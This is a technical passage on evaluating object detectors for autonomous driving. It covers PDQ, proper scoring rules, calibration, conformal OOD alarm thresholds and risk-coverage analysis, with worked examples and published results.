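The last decision is whether labelling an unknown object as a known class is a dangerous error. In open-set detection it always counts as an error, whereas the standard of Liao and colleagues is based only on the box. The results for RT-DETR on COCO-farther show how much this choice matters.

| OOD score | Objects found | Objects misclassified | Objects with a matching box |
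|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.0% | 0.2% | 25.2% |
| Highest class probability | 11.8% | 15.4% | 27.2% |
| Energy | 0.0% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

If only an alarm counts, the first score is by far the best and the third is useless. If any matching box counts, the three scores are almost equal, because the perception network has drawn the boxes and the OOD detector adds little. The ignored objects, nearly three quarters of the total, are a danger under both rules.

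Neither rule suits every case. The planner predicts an object's movement from its label, so it may predict that a moose labelled as a car will keep to its lane. A fallen traffic sign correctly boxed as a traffic sign is worse, since the planner may not treat signs as obstacles. It is reasonable to count a misclassified object as safe only if the planner would respond to the wrong label at least as cautiously as to an unknown obstacle.

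Whether an alarm should count as a hit also depends on what the vehicle does with the flagged box. If the software rejects the box and the planner continues with the remaining objects, a correctly flagged pallet disappears from the list and the vehicle may drive into it, even though the evaluation would record a hit. An alarm should count only if the box stays in the list as an obstacle of unknown type or if the alarm starts the fallback.

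## Scoring stated uncertainty with probability-based detection quality

A fixed overlap threshold sorts boxes into matches and failures, although some boxes are far more reliable than others. Some perception networks also estimate the likely error in each box. Probability-based detection quality (PDQ) grades these estimates together with the number of objects found and missed. Hall, Dayoub and colleagues introduced the score in *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) because the usual scores ignore uncertainty about position.

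### Class probabilities and blurred boxes

An ordinary object detection network gives each box one label, one confidence value and four exact edges. A probabilistic object detector outputs two things for each object:

- a probability for every known class, such as car 0.80, van 0.15 and bus 0.05
- a box whose top-left and bottom-right corners are Gaussian (normal) distributions, each with a mean position and a covariance matrix that describes how far off the corner may be

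A pixel is inside the box if the top-left corner lies above and to the left of it and the bottom-right corner lies below and to the right. Multiplying the probabilities of these two events gives the probability that the pixel belongs to the box. Suppose the left edge has a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the other edges are far away. The probability is then 0.5 for a pixel on the expected left edge, 0.84 for a pixel 10 pixels inside it, and 0.16 for a pixel 10 pixels outside it.

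A planner could use this spread to decide how much room to leave. If it stays two standard deviations away from a parked van, it leaves 0.2 metres when the standard deviation is 0.1 metres and 1 metre when it is 0.5 metres. Harakeh and Waslander (2021) explain in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* that wrong detections with too little stated uncertainty lead to bad plans, while correct detections with too much get less weight when the vehicle combines several sensors.

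In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Feng, Harakeh and colleagues compare the main ways networks estimate uncertainty. An extra output layer can predict the variance directly. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. A deep ensemble measures how much the answers vary across several separately trained networks.

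Speed limits the choice of method. The example vehicle's camera records 10 frames a second. On one graphics card, the plain network in the review processed 22 frames a second and the version with an extra output layer processed 15, but ensembles of five processed only 3 to 6, and ten dropout runs only 2 to 3. *Stochastic-YOLO* (Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues, 2020) speeds up dropout by repeating only the last few layers, so that ten runs took two to three times as long as one, instead of ten times.

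### How PDQ is built

The evaluator computes two losses for each pairing of a detection with a labelled object in the same image. *P* is the probability that a pixel belongs to the detection.

foreground loss = −(sum of ln *P* over the object's pixels) / (number of the object's pixels)

background loss = −(sum of ln(1 − *P*) over detected pixels outside the true box) / (number of the object's pixels)

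The foreground loss grows when the detection gives parts of the object a low probability, and the background loss grows when it gives the surroundings a high one. Pixels inside the true box but not on the object, such as the road between a cyclist's wheels, count towards neither. If the labels contain only boxes, the evaluator treats the whole box as the object. The two losses give the spatial quality:

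spatial quality = e^−(foreground loss + background loss)

Label quality is the probability that the detection gives to the true class, even if another class has a higher one. The pairwise quality is the geometric mean of the two:

pairwise quality = √(spatial quality × label quality)

All these qualities lie between 0 and 1, and if either part is zero, so is the result.

Suppose a car is 50 pixels wide and 20 tall and fills its true box, so it has 1,000 pixels. The predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. It covers 800 of the car's pixels, leaves out 200 on the left and includes 200 pixels of road on the right. The IoU is 800 / 1,200, or 0.67, which counts as a match under the usual threshold of 0.5. The network gives the class "car" a probability of 0.8.

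Suppose first that the network also outputs a spread for the edges. As a simplification, *P* is 0.9 for the 800 shared pixels, 0.35 for the 200 car pixels outside the predicted box, 0.65 for the 200 road pixels inside it, and zero elsewhere.

1. Foreground loss: (800 × 0.105 + 200 × 1.050) / 1,000 = 0.294
2. Background loss: (200 × 1.050) / 1,000 = 0.210
3. Spatial quality: e^−0.504 = 0.604
4. Pairwise quality: √(0.604 × 0.8) = 0.70

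An ordinary network outputs a box with no spread, so Hall and colleagues give every pixel inside the box a probability of 1 − ε and every pixel outside it ε, with ε = 10⁻¹⁴ to avoid an infinite loss. Each of the 400 wrong pixels then has a loss of 32.2 instead of 1.05. For the same box, the spatial quality drops to 0.0000025 and the pairwise quality to 0.0014.

The value of ε therefore strongly affects the scores of ordinary boxes. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate detection networks without labels, uses pairwise PDQ as a baseline on the KITTI driving images and sets ε to 0.1. With that value, the same car would have a quality of 0.54 if only pixels inside the predicted box are counted as background. Scores for ordinary networks from two papers are comparable only if both used the same ε.

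Next, the evaluator pairs detections with objects to maximize the total quality in the image. Suppose detection A has a quality of 0.8 with car 1 and 0.7 with car 2, while detection B has 0.6 with car 1 and zero with car 2. Pairing A with car 1 would leave B with car 2, where its quality is zero, for a total of 0.8. Pairing A with car 2 and B with car 1 gives 1.3, so the evaluator uses that pairing. Each object can have only one match, so a second box on the same car counts as a false positive. An object without a match counts as a miss.

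The score for the whole test set is

PDQ = sum of all pairwise qualities / (matches + misses + ghosts)

### Results on COCO

Hall and colleagues tested ordinary and probabilistic networks on 5,000 photographs from COCO, which contain 36,781 labelled objects. SSD, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN are ordinary networks. MC-Dropout SSD processes each image 20 times with dropout. The probFRCNN network is a Faster R-CNN that measures the spread among overlapping boxes, most of which a network normally discards as duplicates. The table also gives mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detection, which uses confidence only to rank the boxes. All networks discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.5.

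| Network | mAP | PDQ | Spatial quality | Label quality | Matches | Ghosts | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probFRCNN | 35.5% | 28.4% | 45.0% | 90.7% | 23,434 | 10,016 | 13,347 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 88.2% | 24,523 | 20,444 | 12,258 |
| MC-Dropout SSD | 15.8% | 12.8% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 10,510 | 2,165 | 26,271 |
| SSD | 15.0% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 80.2% | 8,999 | 4,746 | 27,782 |
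| YOLOv3 | 29.7% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95.8% | 17,390 | 7,728 | 19,391 |

The 23,434 matches of probFRCNN have a mean pairwise quality of 0.567, so their qualities add up to about 13,287. Dividing that by the total number of matches, ghosts and misses, 46,797, gives probFRCNN a score of 28.4 per cent.

The ordinary networks score low mainly because their boxes have hard edges. YOLOv3 has the best label quality in the table and the worst spatial quality. The two versions of SSD have almost the same mAP, but the dropout version's PDQ is more than three times as high.

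A simulation supports the spatial part of the score. Hall and colleagues displaced the corners of true boxes at random with a known variance and gave each box a stated variance. For each true variance, PDQ was highest when the stated variance matched it. Overstating uncertainty also lowers the score. In one of their examples, a box fits a laptop almost perfectly but has a very uncertain right edge, and its spatial quality is only 65 per cent. A less accurate box around a person in the same photograph, with more suitable stated uncertainty, reaches 87.5 per cent.

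In their review, Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested eight probabilistic versions of one network on BDD100K road scenes. All eight had an mAP between 26.9 and 29.2 per cent, but the six that predict variance directly had a PDQ between 32 and 37 per cent, while the other two had only about 18 per cent. One of those two measures the spread among duplicate boxes, much as probFRCNN does, so the method behind the best COCO result was not the best method.

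### PDQ as safety evidence

Lowering the confidence threshold of MC-Dropout SSD shows how PDQ weighs errors.

| Confidence threshold | PDQ | Matches | Ghosts | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.8% | 10,510 | 2,165 | 26,271 |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 24,843 | 461,074 | 11,938 |

At the lower threshold, the network misses 32 per cent of the objects instead of 71 per cent, yet PDQ falls by nine tenths. The number of ghosts per image rises from fewer than one to 92. A vehicle could not drive if it braked for each of them, so the low score is reasonable in this case, but PDQ does not account for the consequences of a ghost or a miss on the road.

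Each ghost or miss adds one to the number of cases in the formula. Finding a missed object turns a miss into a match, which adds its quality to the total and leaves the number of cases unchanged. PDQ therefore stays the same if each newly found object of average quality comes with (matches + misses + ghosts) / matches new ghosts, which is about two for probFRCNN. If a vehicle could tolerate ten more ghosts to find one more pedestrian, a change that made this trade would make the vehicle safer but lower its PDQ.

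In the COCO table, MC-Dropout SSD also has a higher PDQ than the ordinary Faster R-CNN (12.8 against 11.9 per cent) despite missing more than twice as many objects.

Very different networks can also have the same score. On 10,000 objects with no false detections, one network could find 2,840 perfectly and miss the rest, while another finds all of them with a quality of 0.284. Both have a PDQ of 28.4 per cent. A safety case that cites PDQ also needs to report the counts and the average qualities.

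The average quality of the matches is no better as a substitute. *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (Skinner, Hall and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition on simulated indoor video, scored by PDQ. On an early leaderboard, the entry with the best average quality, 0.499, missed 83 per cent of the objects. The leading entry had an average of 0.482 and missed 67 per cent.

Even the count of misses needs careful interpretation, because any quality above zero counts as a match. In one example from Hall and colleagues, a box covers only 16 per cent of an aeroplane's pixels and has a quality of 0.0000036, yet the aeroplane is not counted as missed. In another, a box around a person has so little stated uncertainty at the bottom edge that its quality counts as zero. The evaluation records a miss and a ghost, although the network found the person.

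The competition also excluded objects less than 10 pixels wide or tall, or with fewer than 100 pixels in total. With the camera from the previous section, such a test would exclude a pedestrian half a metre wide at distances beyond 50 metres. The stopping distance from 130 km/h is much longer than that.

Standard PDQ gives every object the same weight, whether it is a pedestrian in the lane or a parked car across the street. An evaluator could add the criticality weights described earlier.

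PDQ gives no credit for detecting unknown objects. A pallet has no true class in a network trained only on road users, so ignoring it doesn't lower the score, but drawing a box around it counts as a false positive. A network that reports unknown obstacles can therefore score worse than one that doesn't. PDQ is also an average over unconnected photographs, with no unit of time or distance, so it can't be converted into errors per hour.

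PDQ can support the narrower claim that the stated spread fits the network's real errors. The developer has to show this if the planner sets its clearance from that spread, and a high spatial quality on known road users supports it. The two losses are worth reporting separately because the foreground loss shows whether the detection covers the whole object, which Liao and colleagues treat as the safety requirement, while the background loss mostly concerns road that the vehicle could have used.

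### Higher scores from post-processing

A developer can raise PDQ without improving the network's perception. *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (Ammirato and Berg, 2019) describes an entry that came second in the competition with an ordinary network and a few rules applied to its output. On one validation scene, discarding all boxes with a confidence below 0.5 raised PDQ from 5.7 to 15.8 per cent, but also raised the number of missed objects from 7,978 to 10,546. Ammirato and Berg then set the confidence of every remaining box to 1.0, because this gave the highest score. The table shows the effect of changing the boxes as well.

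| Change to every box | PDQ |
|---|---|
| No spread at the corners | 6.5% |
| The same fixed variance of 5 at every corner | 15.5% |
| Variance set to 20 per cent of the box size | 16.4% |
| The same, with boxes 10 per cent smaller | 18.1% |
| The same, with boxes 20 per cent smaller | 14.7% |

The fixed variance can be defended. Boxes have errors, so a constant spread close to the average error is more accurate than none, and PDQ should reward it. But the planner can't use a constant spread to identify a particularly bad box. Shrinking the boxes is harder to defend, because it deliberately makes every position estimate too small.

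Setting the confidence to 1.0 raises the PDQ label score for correct detections without increasing the penalty for false positives, which count the same whatever their confidence. Ammirato and Berg themselves call the trick contrary to the spirit of the measure.

Even for matched boxes, accurate probabilities don't give the highest score. Suppose 70 per cent of the objects that look a certain way are cars and 30 per cent are vans, and spatial quality is the same for all of them. With accurate outputs of 0.70 and 0.30, the average square root of label quality is 0.7 × √0.70 + 0.3 × √0.30 = 0.750. Overconfident outputs of 0.84 and 0.16 raise it to 0.762.

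Feng and colleagues list two further limits. PDQ assumes that the positions of box corners follow a Gaussian distribution, so it cannot evaluate networks that output a different distribution. It is also defined for flat images and has no simple extension to three-dimensional boxes, which a planner needs to determine an object's distance.

PDQ evaluates a network at a single confidence threshold, which the user must choose. It needs no threshold for the overlap between boxes, so Hall and colleagues' description of it as threshold-free is only partly right. In tests by Azevedo and colleagues on COCO, the choice of confidence threshold changed which of two versions of YOLOv3 scored higher. At a threshold of 0.5, the version with a 25 per cent dropout rate scored 20.3 per cent, and a version retrained with a 75 per cent rate scored 15.2 per cent. At 0.1, the retrained version was slightly ahead,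 with 17.9 per cent against 17.7.

PDQ's dependence on the threshold has some merit. Hall and colleagues want to evaluate the detections that a deployed system would actually report, whereas mAP can rise when a developer lets through thousands of extra false detections. A PDQ measured at the threshold used in service describes performance at that operating point, which AUROC and mAP cannot do.

### Proper scoring rules

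A scoring rule is proper if the accurate distribution gives the best expected score. Harakeh and Waslander state that PDQ is not proper and recommend two rules that are. Lower scores are better in both.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln of the probability, or probability density, that the network gave to the true answer. In the example of cars and vans, the accurate outputs have an average NLL of 0.611 and the exaggerated ones 0.672, so exaggeration no longer pays. For the position of a single edge with a Gaussian distribution, leaving out a constant,

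NLL = error² / (2 × variance) + ln(standard deviation)

The energy score is the average distance from samples of the predicted distribution to the true position, minus half the average distance between two samples. The table gives both scores for an edge that is 10 pixels off.

| Stated standard deviation | NLL | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 pixels | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 50 pixels | 3.9 | 12.5 |

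NLL and the energy score are both best at a spread of 10 pixels, but NLL penalizes a spread that is too small far more than one that is too large, and the energy score does the reverse. Too small a spread around a pedestrian is the more dangerous mistake, since the planner may pass too close. However, a network that attaches a huge spread to every box still does fairly well on NLL alone.

Harakeh and Waslander found this effect in practice. They trained three kinds of network on COCO, once with NLL as the training objective and once with the energy score. In two of the three, training with NLL produced wide distributions even for accurate boxes. For DETR, the most affected network, the calibration error of the box positions was 0.051 after training with NLL and 0.007 with the energy score. They conclude that no single scoring rule captures everything and recommend reporting both scores.

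They also recommend scoring different errors separately. They count a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 as correct, one between 0.1 and 0.5 as badly placed, and one at or below 0.1 as a false detection. A false detection has no true position to compare with, so they grade only its class probabilities, with "background" as the right answer. PDQ is more complete in one respect, because this scheme leaves out missed objects: a network that draws no box outputs no distribution to grade.

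On the road scenes in Feng and colleagues' review, PDQ and NLL mostly agreed. The six networks with a PDQ above 32 per cent had position NLLs between 13 and 16, and the two near 18 per cent had position NLLs above 2,400. PDQ showed this large difference in quality despite its theoretical flaw, though the flaw could matter when comparing two networks with similar scores.

### Calibration error and self-aware detectors

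A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among detections with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 per cent should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts detections into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size. Suppose 800 detections have a confidence of 0.9 and 85 per cent of them are correct, while 200 have a confidence of 0.6 and 40 per cent are correct. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

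A detector can have a low calibration error even when its confidence is uninformative. In this example, 760 of the 1,000 detections are correct, so a network that output 0.76 for every one of them would have a calibration error of zero, but the planner could not use those scores to tell good boxes from bad ones. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to separate good boxes from bad.

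A safety case can use the same idea to test the stated uncertainty of positions. If an edge follows its stated Gaussian distribution, the object extends more than two standard deviations beyond the expected edge in 2.3 per cent of cases. If a developer measures 10 per cent on pedestrians, a clearance of two standard deviations is too small more than four times as often as the network's output implies.

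Miscalibration is common. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reviews earlier findings that modern networks tend to be overconfident. In *Can We Trust You?* (2019), Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues found a similar problem in a lidar object detection network and reduced it considerably with three recalibration methods.

Detectors that are well calibrated on familiar images may be less so on new ones. Harakeh and Waslander measured the calibration error of class probabilities on COCO and on OpenImages photographs with the same classes. For the three networks trained with the energy score, the error was 36 to 72 per cent higher on OpenImages.

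Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure calibration in object detection. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) notes that the usual plots consider only the most probable class. Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023) offer several formal definitions and three new metrics in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*. *Beyond Classification* (2023) proposes an estimate of calibration error that can also be used in training, where it consistently reduced the error on street scenes and general photographs. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues find pitfalls in the common practice of combining a calibration error with average precision.

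*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) argues that existing calibration metrics don't cover both class and position, and that tests of OOD detection for object detectors are unsound. Its self-aware object detection task evaluates several abilities together. The detector must be able to reject a whole image as too uncertain, and its confidence in its detections on the images it accepts must be calibrated.

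The task is scored with LaECE, a calibration error that takes position into account, and DAQ, an overall score. In slides on the same work, Dokania, Oksuz and Joy put LaECE at roughly 10 to 20 per cent for their baseline networks and report clearly better results on the validation set than on the test data. The task includes rejecting images, so it is closer than PDQ to what a monitor does. But its overall score can't replace the miss rate at the rejection threshold, for the same reasons that PDQ can't.

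Stated uncertainty can also serve as the score of an OOD detector. Harakeh and Waslander found that the spread of false detections was smallest on COCO, larger on OpenImages photographs of the same classes, and largest on photographs with none of the known classes, whichever training objective they used. They call this reliable, but a difference between whole distributions doesn't give a miss rate at any threshold.

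A later comparison is less favourable to the spread. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tests how well nine probabilistic networks flag degraded images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Plain confidence consistently had a higher AUROC than measures based on entropy or box covariance. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on the network's detections, clearly outperformed confidence. Confidence and spread are also available only for boxes the network draws, so neither can raise an alarm when fog is so thick that the network draws no boxes.

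## Fixing the alarm threshold before the test

The miss rate in a safety case holds only for the threshold that the vehicle uses. The developer should choose and test that threshold in this order:

1. State a false alarm budget, the largest number of false alarms per hour that the vehicle can tolerate.
2. Convert the budget into a rate per frame and find the threshold that meets it on ID data. These data must be separate from the data that trained the network and the detector.
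3. Freeze the threshold, together with the network, the detector and every setting that affects the score.
4. Measure misses on OOD sets that played no part in the first three steps.

Developers set the false-alarm budget first because they can record plenty of ordinary driving but can't collect the unfamiliar objects that the vehicle has not yet encountered. The size of the budget depends on the fallback, meaning what the vehicle does after an alarm. A vehicle that brakes hard at every alarm can tolerate far fewer false alarms than one that only slows down a little.

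### A false alarm budget for the example vehicle

In 50 hours of driving, 30 of the example vehicle's 1.8 million frames show a relevant unfamiliar object. At 95 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the detector flags 28.5 of these on average, along with about 90,000 ordinary frames. About 0.03 per cent of the flagged frames therefore show such an object. The table repeats the calculation for stricter rates.

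| False alarm rate per frame | False alarm frames per hour | False alarm frames in 50 hours | Correct share of alarm frames at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 90,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 1,800 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 180 | 14% |
| 1 in 360,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 85% |

Real detectors lose recall as the threshold rises, so 95 per cent recall is optimistic for the lower rows. Even so, a detector with only 10 per cent recall in the bottom row would flag 3 relevant frames and 5 ordinary ones, so 38 per cent of the flagged frames would be relevant. When relevant frames are this rare, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate.

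The false-alarm rate on ID data doesn't include needless alarms for harmless unfamiliar things, such as the horse in the fenced field or the poster on the wall, so the developer has to reserve part of the budget for those. If the vehicle reacted only after several flagged frames, the rate per frame could be higher.

The bottom row, one false alarm frame in 10 hours, is a rate of about 3 in a million. A test set of 10,000 ID images can't measure a rate that low, because the smallest nonzero rate it can show is 1 in 10,000, which is 36 times the budget. If the developer raises the threshold until none of the images triggers an alarm, the measured rate is zero, but it would probably be zero whether the true rate was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2 million. For the example vehicle, 10,000 consecutive frames cover less than 17 minutes of driving.

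### Why the test objects must stay out of the choice

Suppose a developer has 50 OOD objects and sets the threshold just below their lowest score, so the measured miss rate is zero. A new object of the same kind has about a 1 in 51 chance of scoring lower than all 50, so the developer should expect to miss about 2 per cent of such objects. This error is small because the new object comes from the same population as the 50. The miss rate for other kinds of object could be anything, because the 50 scores put no limit on it.

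Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how large the error can become. They set up each detector using one familiar and one unfamiliar image collection, then replaced the unfamiliar collection with a different one for testing. They ran 308 such combinations for each method. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the first two collections did so almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68 per cent in the tests with the new collection. Half the images in each test were familiar, so if the classifier still got nearly all of those right, it missed about 64 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

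Accuracy was overestimated most for methods with more freedom to adapt to the first unfamiliar collection, so this is less of a problem for a detector with a single threshold than for a trained classifier. It can still happen, as ODIN's results on the SVHN house numbers showed. On the study's more complex images, the methods averaged only 60 to 78 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The study tested detectors from 2018 on small photographs, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the reason for using a third collection still applies.

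Even with a frozen threshold, a developer can understate the miss rate by testing several versions of a detector and reporting only the best result. For example, if ten versions each have a true miss rate of 20 per cent, are tested on the same 50 objects, and their misses are unrelated, the lowest measured miss rate will be about 12 per cent on average. Reporting that figure would understate the true miss rate by two fifths.

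A developer who lowers the threshold after seeing too many misses in a test has used the test objects to choose the threshold. The final measurement then needs new objects, rather than a repeat of the test on the same ones.

### Quantiles, validation sets and costs

The simplest way to set the threshold is to rank the scores of held-out ID frames and take a quantile. For a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on 10,000 frames, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. This needs no OOD data, but it doesn't guarantee the same rate on other frames, such as those from other roads, and it doesn't measure misses. The developer should check the top-scoring frames for unlabelled unknown objects, which would push the threshold too high.

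A separate OOD validation set lets the developer see both kinds of error when choosing a threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues accept this as long as the set plays no part in the final evaluation, and Shafaei and colleagues recommend filling it with the widest variety of anomalies available. But the miss rate on the validation set doesn't carry over to other objects. A threshold that balances the two errors can also exceed any realistic false alarm budget. The CIFAR-100 threshold, for example, gave ODIN almost 20 per cent false alarms. It is safer to set each detector's threshold to the same false alarm budget on ID data, then use the validation set to choose between the detectors.

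A developer without any OOD images can instead set the threshold using familiar images that the network gets wrong. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) tested this and found that the resulting threshold was always stricter than the best one for OOD images. Detection usually got somewhat worse but stayed acceptable. A stricter threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed OOD images, but this method may not give a stricter threshold for every network or object.

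Another approach is to put a cost on each error and minimise the total:

cost per hour = false alarm frames per hour × cost of each + missed objects per hour × cost of each

Suppose threshold A gives the example vehicle 36 false alarm frames an hour and misses 10 per cent of relevant objects, while threshold B gives 3.6 and misses 30 per cent. The vehicle encounters 0.02 relevant objects an hour, so it misses 0.002 an hour with A and 0.006 with B. Threshold A therefore prevents 0.004 misses an hour but adds 32.4 false alarm frames. It is worth choosing only if a miss is at least 8,100 times as bad as a false alarm frame. If relevant objects are twice as common, that ratio drops to 4,050.

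The calculation needs a miss rate and an encounter rate, and both are uncertain. It also doesn't keep either error below a limit. An acceptance criterion is a limit on harm, and reducing unnecessary braking doesn't make a vehicle that exceeds that limit acceptable. Costs are more useful for setting the budget, or for choosing among thresholds that all meet the criterion.

### Conformal thresholds

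Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a quantile into a guarantee. The developer scores *n* held-out ID frames, the calibration set. For each new frame, the detector computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if a frame's p-value is no greater than the chosen false alarm rate α. With 10,000 calibration frames, a new frame that scores higher than all but four of them has a p-value of 5 / 10,001, or 0.05 per cent, and triggers an alarm at α = 0.1 per cent.

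If the new frame is ordinary, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, apart from ties, so the chance that it lands among the highest-scoring fraction α is at most α. This guarantee holds for any score and any network. *iDECODe* (2022), for instance, uses it to bound the false alarm rate of a detector that checks how the network responds to transformed copies of an input.

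The argument assumes that the calibration frames and the new frame are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Driving data easily violates this assumption. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so 10,000 frames from one trip contain far less information than 10,000 frames from separate trips. Frames recorded in summer also aren't exchangeable with frames from a winter morning.

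Even with exchangeable frames, the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this gives little assurance to a company with one expensive data set. In their example, a system works on average for researchers with different data, but some of them by chance get too many false alarms.

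Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, showed the effect on SVHN. They split its extra images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set a target of 10 per cent each time and measured the false alarm rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images. The results scattered around 10 per cent in close agreement with the theory, which predicts a beta distribution:

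true false alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (*n* + 1) × α rounded down

For a target of 10 per cent, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, but the relative error grows as the target shrinks. At 0.1 per cent, ℓ is 10, and the true rate lies between about 0.05 and 0.17 per cent in 19 cases out of 20. For the example vehicle, a planned 36 false alarm frames an hour could be anywhere from 17 to 62.

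A stricter threshold can protect against an unlucky calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the beta distribution to search for a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below the target with a stated probability, and *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives the same type of guarantee. To be 90 per cent sure that the false alarm rate stays below 0.1 per cent, a developer with 10,000 calibration frames would raise an alarm only above the sixth-highest calibration score instead of the tenth. Bates and colleagues also provide an upper bound on the false alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so a developer may look at the calibration scores before choosing a threshold.

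Novello and colleagues propose the same kind of correction for published metrics, with certification in mind. Requiring 99 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate was not understated lowered AUROC by roughly one to two points on the OpenOOD benchmark. The correction applies only to false alarms, so the recall in the same curve is still the uncorrected figure from the OOD test images.

None of these guarantees covers misses, because the threshold depends only on ID scores. A detector that outputs random numbers would have the same guarantee. At α = 0.1 per cent, it would flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary frames and also only 0.1 per cent of frames with an overturned truck. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which sets a conformal threshold for robots, acknowledges that its guarantee applies only to ID data.

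A budget of one false alarm frame in 10 hours allows a false alarm rate of 1 / 360,000. With 10,000 calibration frames, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / 10,001, which is larger than that rate, so the detector would never raise an alarm. It would meet its false alarm guarantee but miss every out-of-distribution frame. For any alarm to be possible at that level, the developer needs at least 359,999 calibration frames, or ten hours of recording, and more in practice because neighbouring frames are so similar.

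The ranking argument would also bound the miss rate if the developer could calibrate on unfamiliar objects exchangeable with those on the road. But nobody has a sample of the objects vehicles will meet in future, so a measured miss rate always relies on a judgement about how well the test objects represent them.

### Risk and coverage

A detector can also reject individual outputs of the perception network instead of inputs. A developer can then describe the threshold by its coverage and selective risk, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines in the usual way. Coverage is the share of outputs that the detector accepts, and selective risk is the average error among those outputs, usually the share that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

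Suppose the 200 positives in the invented test of 1,200 cases are wrong outputs. The detector rejects 230 outputs and accepts 970, of which 20 are wrong. Coverage is 970 / 1,200, or 81 per cent. Rejecting the 230 outputs lowers risk from 200 / 1,200, or 16.7 per cent, to 20 / 970, or 2.1 per cent.

Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, proposes using the risk-coverage curve to connect machine-learning results to safety requirements. A safety engineer sets the highest acceptable risk, and the developer looks for the threshold that gives the most coverage without exceeding it.

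Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* with three segmentation networks, which assign one of 19 classes to every pixel. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities. For each class, the researchers recorded the networks' outputs for correctly classified training pixels. The detector measured the Mahalanobis distance from a new pixel's output to the recorded outputs for its predicted class, and rejected the pixel if the distance was too large.

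As an example, they required a risk of at most 15 per cent with at least half the pixels accepted. They tested the networks on unseen Cityscapes images and on three other datasets: KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, A2D2 from south-east Germany, and BDD100K from the United States and Israel. The table shows two of the networks, a DeepLab and a PSPNet. "Pixels lost" is the share of pixels without an accepted prediction when the risk is 15 per cent.

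| Test set | DeepLab: risk before | DeepLab: pixels lost | PSPNet: risk before | PSPNet: pixels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 19.1% | 1.3% | 17.5% | 0.8% |
| KITTI-360, training part | 23.9% | 1.7% | 25.6% | 5.4% |
| KITTI-360, validation part | 25.3% | 6.5% | 27.2% | 13.8% |
| A2D2 | 31.2% | 57.3% | 40.6% | 99.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 42.6% | 99.4% | 53.1% | 99.9% |
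| BDD100K, Israel | 42.7% | 99.9% | 54.9% | 99.8% |

Rejection worked well on scenes close to the training data. On BDD100K, the detector could reach the target only by discarding nearly the whole image, which would leave the vehicle without a usable camera. Accepting half the pixels there would have given even DeepLab, the best of the three networks, a risk of 28.6 per cent. On A2D2, DeepLab would have passed if the limit had been 15.24 per cent instead of 15, so a very small change in the requirement can determine whether a network passes.

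Risk in this study is 1 minus the IoU, averaged over classes, so a risk of 15 per cent doesn't mean that 15 per cent of the accepted pixels are wrong. A few pixels of a rare class can change the average considerably, which helps explain how DeepLab's risk on KITTI-360 could fall by 9 percentage points with under 2 per cent of the pixels lost. Coverage doesn't show where the lost pixels are. Losing 2 per cent of an image's pixels matters little if they show sky, but they could show a pedestrian.

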